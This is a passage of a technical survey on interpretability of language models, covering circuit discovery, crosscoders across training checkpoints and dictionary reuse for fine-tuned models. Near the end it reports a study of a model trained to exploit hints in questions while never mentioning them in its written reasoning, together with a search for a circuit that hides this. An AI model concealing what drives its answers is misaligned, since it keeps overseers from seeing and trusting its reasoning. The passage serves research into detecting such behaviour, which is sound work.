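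For a feature that responds to Chinese text, the largest virtual weights were also among the most helpful. But across the model, both helpful and harmful weights occurred at every size, while the most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful. Removing the least effective 70% raised the loss from 3.38 by only about 0.01, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07.

For connections into features, Turner and colleagues recalculated whether the feature would switch on or off without the weight, so effectiveness can also reveal inhibition. One feature, for example, activates on new lines in code. Its largest positive weights come from token positions, but position information arriving through attention nearly cancels their effect. The most effective weights include negative ones from other whitespace tokens, which stop the feature from activating on those tokens.

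The filtered model was still far too dense to read. In a random sample, 47.6% of weights were helpful on average. Keeping 90% of their total benefit would take an estimated 2.4% of the weights, or about 8 million, nearly three times as many as the original model has parameters. Turner and colleagues therefore expect finding better units to help more than improving the filters. Both scores are averages over training text, so a weight classed as interference could still matter on unusual inputs. Neither score is practical to compute for all the weights of a large model.

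### A readable structure for addition

Another way to reduce interference is to study a narrow task. Ameisen and colleagues ran Claude 3.5 Haiku on all 10,000 prompts of the form "calc: a+b=" with a and b from 0 to 99, and kept only features active on at least 10 of them. Since only two numbers vary, a plot of a feature's activation over every pair fully describes what the feature does on this task.

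Most of the virtual weights between these features were easy to interpret. Operand features detect properties of one of the numbers, such as its last digit or rough size. They feed lookup features for particular combinations, which feed features for properties of the sum. Features for answers ending in 5 receive input from the lookup features for 6 + 9 and for 7 + 8, so the pathway in the graph for 36 + 59 is one case of a more general pattern. Almost no feature represented the complete answer until the last layers.

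Simple arithmetic shows why something like the lookup features is needed. Before its threshold applies, a feature that reads the two numbers separately computes a sum of the form f(a, b) = p(a) + q(b). Therefore

f(1, 4) + f(2, 3) = f(1, 3) + f(2, 4)

If the feature is active on both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it must also be active on 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, whose sums are not 5, so it can't detect a sum of 5 in one step. Ameisen and colleagues say the same limit applies to the network's neurons. The network therefore also needs an intermediate step, though not necessarily the one the transcoder learned. The interventions on 36 + 59 tested the pathway in the network itself, but only for one of the 10,000 problems.

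### Features too narrow for a general circuit

Most tasks don't have such a tidy set of inputs. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Each feature that promoted the word was active on only some of the prompts, perhaps because each represents a different kind of context. This is called feature splitting, and it got worse as the transcoder grew. A smaller transcoder has more general features but captures less of the computation.

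In a related problem, feature absorption, a narrow feature activates in place of a general one on some inputs. The general feature might then respond to every US city except New York and Los Angeles. A circuit built on it would seem to describe how the model handles US cities but would fail for those two.

Researchers work around splitting by grouping similar features into supernodes, but different members of a group may be active on different prompts, which makes it hard to check whether two prompts share a mechanism. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* proposes clustering the features automatically. This would save labour, but it works on finished graphs and can't add a general feature that the transcoder never learned. "Matryoshka" dictionaries may address splitting more directly, since they are meant to keep both general and specific features.

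### Merging circuits from many prompts

Researchers usually build a circuit for a whole task by averaging each edge's score over many prompts. They can also find a circuit for each prompt and keep the parts that recur. Suppose three prompts give the circuits {A, B, C}, {A, B, D} and {A, E, F}. Keeping the parts found in at least half of the circuits leaves A and B. These make up two-thirds of each of the first two circuits and one-third of the third, an average of 56%.

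Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, used this measure of reuse on six tasks and five models with up to 4 billion parameters. They took the 10% of units with the highest EAP-IG scores as the circuit for each of 1,000 prompts per task. They also removed each task's merged circuit and measured accuracy on that task and the others, using 200 new prompts. The table shows their results for Gemma 2 2B. The last column shows how much more accuracy a task lost when they removed its own circuit than when they removed another task's, as a percentage of its original accuracy.

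| Units | Reuse within a task | Extra loss from own circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and whole MLPs | 91–100% on every task | −0.2% |
| Neurons | 9.4% on average | 29.7% |
| SAE features | 17.3% on average | 28.3% |

Circuits of heads and MLPs were consistent from prompt to prompt, but largely because they contained the same components regardless of the task. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components appeared in all six tasks' circuits, and 14 of them were MLPs. Across the five models, the circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56 on average (shared components divided by all components in either circuit). Circuits that EAP-IG and RelP found for the same task overlapped by only 0.23. A large overlap between two tasks' circuits is therefore weak evidence that the tasks share an algorithm.

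Circuits of neurons and features were specific to their tasks but varied from prompt to prompt. This may be partly because the circuits included the top 10% of Gemma's neurons, about 24,000, many of which may matter little. But even in smaller circuits, neurons were reused much less than larger components. Addition was an exception for features, where reuse was 41%, compared with 4% for neurons. This fits the readable structure in Claude, though these were SAE features in a different model.

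The features that recur across prompts may not be the ones that produce the answer. For indirect object identification (IOI), removing the 256 features in Gemma's merged circuit left accuracy at 100%, while removing each prompt's own top features cut the probability of the correct name by a factor of more than 100,000. Li and Subramani conclude that the shared features represent the sentence template and that the features that select the name vary from prompt to prompt. But the prompt-specific circuits had at least 1,000 features, so some of the drop may come from removing more features.

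They did not test cross-layer transcoders or tasks that require several steps, so the figures may not apply to attribution graphs like Anthropic's.

### When rewording changes the circuit

The model can also use different circuits for different prompts. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, traced 1,000 subject–verb agreement prompts separately in GPT-2 small. The sentence templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between them. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard found an overlap of about 0.8 with paraphrased prompts, but they compared circuits averaged over whole datasets, which can blend several mechanisms.

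Wu and colleagues used CEAP, a refinement of EAP-IG. It weights each gradient by how much the activation changes in that step, instead of averaging the gradients equally. When they resampled the prompts, circuits found with CEAP were at least as stable as those found with EAP-IG, so the gap between templates is unlikely to be just noise.

They argue that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable, because people can phrase a task in countless ways. The agreement result doesn't fully support this, because many templates shared just two groups of circuits. There could be far fewer mechanisms than phrasings, but researchers have no principled way to predict which phrasings share a mechanism.

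In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026), Franco, Rohr and colleagues show that circuits can differ even when they contain the same parts. Their method traces the signals that make an attention head attend to a particular token. On IOI prompts, GPT-2 small's circuits clustered by the order of the names. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", the answer is the second name, and the head that copies it receives a signal that a language model labelled "second item in a parallel pair". When the answer is the first name, the same head relies on more general cues about sentence structure. The labels are only suggestive, but the signals also pointed in clearly different directions.

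Pythia-160M's circuits clustered by wording instead, so testing rewordings in one model may miss the rewordings that matter in another. Franco and colleagues found that a multilingual model processed English, Spanish, French and Portuguese prompts with many of the same components but often with different signals. A circuit that includes only heads and MLPs would not show the differences in signals.

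Training models to have sparse weights doesn't seem to solve the problem. Wu and colleagues tested Gao and colleagues' weight-sparse models on two coding tasks and found that the models still used different circuits for different templates. Circuits for different templates overlapped more as sparsity increased, but so did circuits for unrelated tasks. The models may have been reusing the same parts for more purposes rather than merging several mechanisms into one.

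An intervention based on one prompt's circuit can have the opposite of its intended effect on another prompt. In one case, Wu and colleagues found a circuit on one sentence and patched it on a different sentence to make plural verbs more likely, but the model favoured singular verbs instead.

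## Following circuits across training

A circuit description can also become inaccurate because the network changes. Developers save copies of a network, called checkpoints, as they train it, and often fine-tune the finished network for conversation or reasoning. Researchers need units that mean the same thing at every checkpoint to say that a circuit appeared partway through training or that fine-tuning altered it. An attention head keeps its place in the network, but what it does can change. Features are harder to follow because they come from a dictionary that researchers train on one version of the network.

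### Stable algorithms, changing heads

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, tracked circuits of attention heads and MLPs during the training of the Pythia models, which are open models with 154 public checkpoints each. They studied models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, trained on 300 billion tokens. For each of four simple tasks, they used EAP-IG at each checkpoint to find the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance.

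The heads in these circuits changed while performance on the tasks stayed about the same. In the 160-million-parameter model, a head in layer 4 began copying names for indirect object identification (IOI) after about 4 billion tokens, then suddenly stopped at about 30 billion. Late in training, the main head that promoted the next item in a sequence stopped doing so, just as a head in layer 11 started.

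To check whether the algorithm had also stayed the same, Tigges and colleagues worked out the IOI circuit at the end of training. Some heads detect the repeated name, others use this to direct attention away from it, and the last group copies the right name or suppresses the wrong one. For each step, they calculated

importance = effect of ablating the step's heads / effect of ablating everything that could affect the next step

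If ablating the heads lowers the logit difference by 1.5 and ablating every possible source lowers it by 2.5, the score is 60%. The measured scores were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the last step, and they did not shift dramatically when heads changed function.

This is good evidence that the algorithm outlasted particular heads, because the researchers identified the heads anew at each checkpoint by what the heads did. But they were looking for the algorithm they had found at the end of training, and a score of 60% does not rule out another mechanism. They tested only IOI this way, and warn that harder tasks may allow a greater variety of algorithms.

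Later work supports the finding that circuits form early. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) reports that most circuit formation happened in about the first 5,000 training steps, after which the number of heads involved in induction levelled off at 33 to 43. Individual heads may still have changed while the total held steady, so this result is compatible with the turnover in Pythia.

Li and Subramani also tracked component reuse across prompts during the training of OLMo-2-1B. Reuse peaked within the first 32 billion tokens and then declined, so a mechanism that looks stable on average may become more varied from prompt to prompt. But the model's accuracy was around chance for most of training, so the early reuse may come from components that process every prompt rather than from a shared way of solving the task.

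Comparisons between checkpoints also need a measure of how much circuits vary at a single checkpoint. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026), which concerns fine-tuning and other training after the main run, proposes finding circuits on two random fifths of the data and correlating their edge rankings. Without this check, a researcher could mistake sampling noise for the effect of training. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard's resampled circuits overlapped by only 0.56 even though the network hadn't changed, so the same overlap between two checkpoints would be little evidence of a change.

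### Keeping features comparable

The least compute-intensive way to compare features is to train one dictionary, usually on the finished network, and use it at every checkpoint. The labels then stay the same, but the dictionary only has features for concepts found in the finished network. If an earlier checkpoint represents one of these concepts in a different direction, the concept will seem to be missing. Anything that only the earlier checkpoint represents will end up in the reconstruction error.

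Training a new dictionary for each checkpoint gives a better fit, but the researcher then has to match features across checkpoints. *sparse features through time* reports that features can be matched between SAEs for different checkpoints of Pythia-70M, and that simpler features appear earlier. But dictionaries for the same network can differ when they start from different random values, so a feature without a match isn't necessarily new.

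A crosscoder learns one shared set of features for all the checkpoints. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues introduced crosscoders to compare layers or models, and later researchers applied them to checkpoints. If x_c is the activation vector of checkpoint c at one layer, the crosscoder computes

f = ReLU(Σ_c E_c x_c + b)

x̂_c = D_c f + b_c

Each checkpoint has its own encoder matrix E_c and decoder matrix D_c, but the feature activations f are common to all of them. The basic loss is

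loss = Σ_c ‖x_c − x̂_c‖² + λ Σ_c Σᵢ fᵢ‖d_cᵢ‖

where d_cᵢ is feature i's decoder vector for checkpoint c. If a feature doesn't help to reconstruct a checkpoint, its decoder vector there adds to the penalty without reducing the error, so training shrinks it. Suppose a feature's decoder vectors have lengths of 0.02, 0.04, 0.7 and 1.0 at four successive checkpoints. The crosscoder then dates the feature's appearance to between the second and third. The activations can't provide this date, because a later checkpoint can switch the shared feature on even when an earlier one doesn't represent the concept.

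### What crosscoders found in pretraining

In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) trained crosscoders on 32 checkpoints of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B, from the random starting weights to the final step, 143,000. Some features were present from the start, weakened sharply around step 128, recovered and then gradually faded. Most others began to form around step 1,000 and usually lasted for more than 60% of the checkpoints.

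Around step 1,000, the directions of most features also changed so much that they were nearly perpendicular to their earlier ones. They rotated more slowly after that. A dictionary trained on the finished model would therefore probably miss many early features, even where the concept was already present.

The date of a mechanism's appearance also depends on whether researchers track attention heads or features. Tigges and colleagues found that induction heads emerged soon after 2 billion tokens, or about step 1,000. In Pythia-6.9B, Ge and colleagues found that induction features mostly appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000. Heads may be able to copy repeated text long before the middle layer has features for it. The dates of late features are imprecise because the last eight checkpoints were nearly 14,000 steps apart.

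To check whether decoder length reflects a feature's strength, Ge and colleagues trained a linear classifier at each checkpoint to predict from the activations whether the feature was active. The classifiers' errors had an average correlation of −0.867 with decoder length. Features with longer decoder vectors therefore tended to be easier to detect in the activations, though this doesn't show that the network used them.

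They tested whether the models used the features by ablating them. On subject–verb agreement, induction and IOI, removing a few tens of features disrupted performance, and keeping only a few tens recovered it. In sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are", features for plural nouns appeared before features that mark the phrase between the subject and the verb. Three features for such phrases were each the most important at different points in training. These results concern features at a single layer, so they show which information mattered but not the steps that produced it.

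In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) trained crosscoders on pairs and triplets of checkpoints from Pythia, OLMo and the multilingual BLOOM, each with about a billion parameters. They chose checkpoints where accuracy on agreement tasks or the models' activations changed noticeably. For Pythia, these came after 128 million, 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens. Its accuracy rose from about 50% to over 90% between the first and third checkpoints, then levelled off.

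Decoder length shows how strongly a checkpoint represents a feature, not whether the feature matters to a task. Bayazit and colleagues therefore estimated the effect of removing each feature at each checkpoint, using integrated gradients, and calculated each checkpoint's share:

share at c = |effect at c| / sum of |effects| at all the checkpoints

A feature for the noun "woman" had shares of 0.55, 0.10 and 0.34 at 1, 4 and 286 billion training tokens. A feature for plural nouns that describe people had shares of 0.02, 0.68 and 0.30, and a feature for prepositions had 0.00, 0.01 and 0.99. Most features that were important at 4 billion tokens still mattered at 286 billion, but others appeared or faded even though accuracy hardly changed. In BLOOM, many early features were specific to one language, and some later ones responded to the same grammatical role in several languages.

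Because this measure uses absolute values, it can miss a reversal in a feature's effect. If a feature raises the correct answer's score by 0.4 at one checkpoint and lowers it by 0.4 at another, each checkpoint gets a share of 0.5, just as if the feature had raised the score by 0.4 at both. Bayazit and colleagues also acknowledge that integrated gradients do not guarantee a causal relationship, and suggest extending the method from individual features to circuits.

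### Features that only seem new

Lindsey and colleagues compared Claude 3 Sonnet with its base model and found that a million crosscoder features fell into three clear groups: shared, base-only and fine-tuned-only. The last two groups each had 4,000 to 5,000 features, most of them hard to interpret. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) showed in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* that the sparsity penalty can produce this division even when both models share the concepts.

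One cause is shrinkage. Suppose a concept has a strength of 1 in the chat model and 0.1 in the base model, its feature has an activation of 1, and λ is 0.3. For decoder lengths d, the losses are

chat: (1 − d)² + 0.3d, which is lowest at d = 0.85

base: (0.1 − d)² + 0.3d, which is lowest at d = 0

The crosscoder reports the feature as chat-only, although the base model also represents the concept, only more weakly.

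The other cause is that the penalty doesn't favour one shared feature over two separate ones. A shared feature with a decoder vector of length 1 for each model has a penalty of 1 + 1. A chat-only feature and a base-only feature for the same concept together have the same penalty, so the crosscoder may split the concept in two. Minder and colleagues found pairs of chat-only and base-only features that pointed in exactly the same direction.

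Their diagnostic, Latent Scaling, takes a supposedly chat-only feature and finds the multiple β of its contribution that best fits each model's activations:

β = the value that minimises Σ ‖β f d_chat − h‖²

Here h is the model's activation vector and the sum runs over many tokens. The ratio of the base model's β to the chat model's is near 0 for a feature specific to the chat model and near 1 for one equally present in both. Repeating the calculation with the crosscoder's errors and with its reconstructions in place of h helps explain why a feature was misclassified. A high ratio for the errors indicates shrinkage, and a high ratio for the reconstructions indicates that other features represent the concept in the base model. In the example above, the crosscoder leaves errors of 0.1 in the base model and 0.15 in the chat model, so the ratio is 0.67, well above the cutoff of 0.2 for a feature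 specific to the chat model.

Minder and colleagues applied this test to the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. Most of the 3,176 chat-only features from the standard crosscoder failed. The researchers then trained a crosscoder with BatchTopK, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest features across a batch of text and does not penalize decoder length. Splitting a concept into two features now uses two of that fixed number instead of one. Most of this crosscoder's chat-only features passed.

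They also tested whether the features accounted for the chat model's behaviour. They added sets of features to the base model's activations, ran the result through the rest of the chat model, and measured how far the output probabilities were from the chat model's own. With BatchTopK, the half of the features ranked most chat-specific by decoder length closed 50% of the gap on the first nine tokens of a response, compared with 6% for the other half. With the standard crosscoder, ranking by decoder length did not identify the features that closed more of the gap, but ranking by Latent Scaling did.

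Even the corrected crosscoder missed much of the difference between the models. Over full responses, its errors contained at least as much of the chat model's distinctive behaviour as its features did. It also can't distinguish a concept learned in fine-tuning from an earlier concept that the chat model uses in new contexts.

The artefact also matters for the pretraining studies. Bayazit and colleagues used the standard penalty, and their measure of effects doesn't correct for it, because a feature with no decoder vector at a checkpoint can't have a measured effect there. A feature that seems to appear late may therefore have been present earlier in a weaker form. Ge and colleagues' penalty also discourages long decoder vectors, but their classifiers partly protect against the artefact because they could detect a concept before its decoder vector grew.

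### Fine-tuned models and the original's dictionary

Training a new dictionary for every fine-tuned model takes a lot of compute, so researchers often reuse the original model's dictionary. Lindsey and colleagues cite earlier evidence that SAEs trained on a base model largely transfer to its fine-tuned versions. Where a dictionary does not transfer, researchers might be able to learn from the mismatch what fine-tuning changed.

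Singhal and Kumar tried this in *Believe it or Not* (2026) on a Gemma 3 1B model that they had trained with reinforcement learning to exploit hints in multiple-choice questions. The model answered 98% of questions correctly with hints and 38% without, but never mentioned the hints in its written reasoning. They ran the original model's cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) on the new model and treated poor reconstruction as a sign of new computation. The poor reconstruction was concentrated in layers 20 to 23. Two features in earlier layers were active in the new model on every prompt tested but never in the original model, which made them candidate parts of a circuit that hides the use of hints.

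The pattern of mismatch was almost the same whether the hint was right or wrong (a correlation of 0.971). Singhal and Kumar regard this as proof that the model had learned to conceal hints regardless of their content. But they also found that the part of the mismatch specific to hints was only about a tenth of the total change from training, and that the CLTs could not separate it from harmless changes in format. Changes common to all the model's answers could produce a high correlation by themselves. The mismatch is therefore weak evidence of a hiding mechanism, although it is good evidence that training changed the network. Comparing the model with a copy trained on the same answer format without hints would be more informative.

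The same ambiguity affects attribution graphs. Suppose a "Texas" feature receives 2.0 from a "Dallas" feature and 0.1 from error nodes before fine-tuning, then 1.2 from the "Dallas" feature and 0.9 from error nodes afterwards. Its total input is still 2.1. Fine-tuning may have created a new route to the feature, or the old route may remain in a form the dictionary no longer captures. The same problem arose with Friedman and Song's edited model, which the original model's CLT reconstructed less well.

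To look for a change without relying on the dictionary, a researcher could replace the activations on "Dallas" in both the original and the fine-tuned model with those from a prompt about a city in another state. She could then compare the effects at several layers. A different pattern of effects would be evidence that the network had changed. If the effects matched, the new graph would more likely be the result of the dictionary fitting the fine-tuned model less well.

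*Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* models the change directly by keeping the base model's MLPs and training a small transcoder beside each one to supply only what fine-tuning added. For a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, adapters with an average of 0.1 to 10 active features per layer matched the model's top prediction on about 86% to 91% of tokens. Without the adapters, the base model's MLPs combined with the rest of the reasoning model matched it on 71.5%.

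Attribution graphs built from these adapters traced words of hesitation, such as "Wait", to about 2.5% of the adapter features. Removing those features from the adapters more than halved response length, with no loss of accuracy on three of four benchmarks. Suppressing them in the reasoning model itself also shortened its responses, with a slight loss of accuracy, so they affect the real model and not just its substitute. But an adapter feature doesn't necessarily represent a new mechanism. Fine-tuning may only have rotated or rescaled the output of an existing one, and the adapter would need features for that change too.
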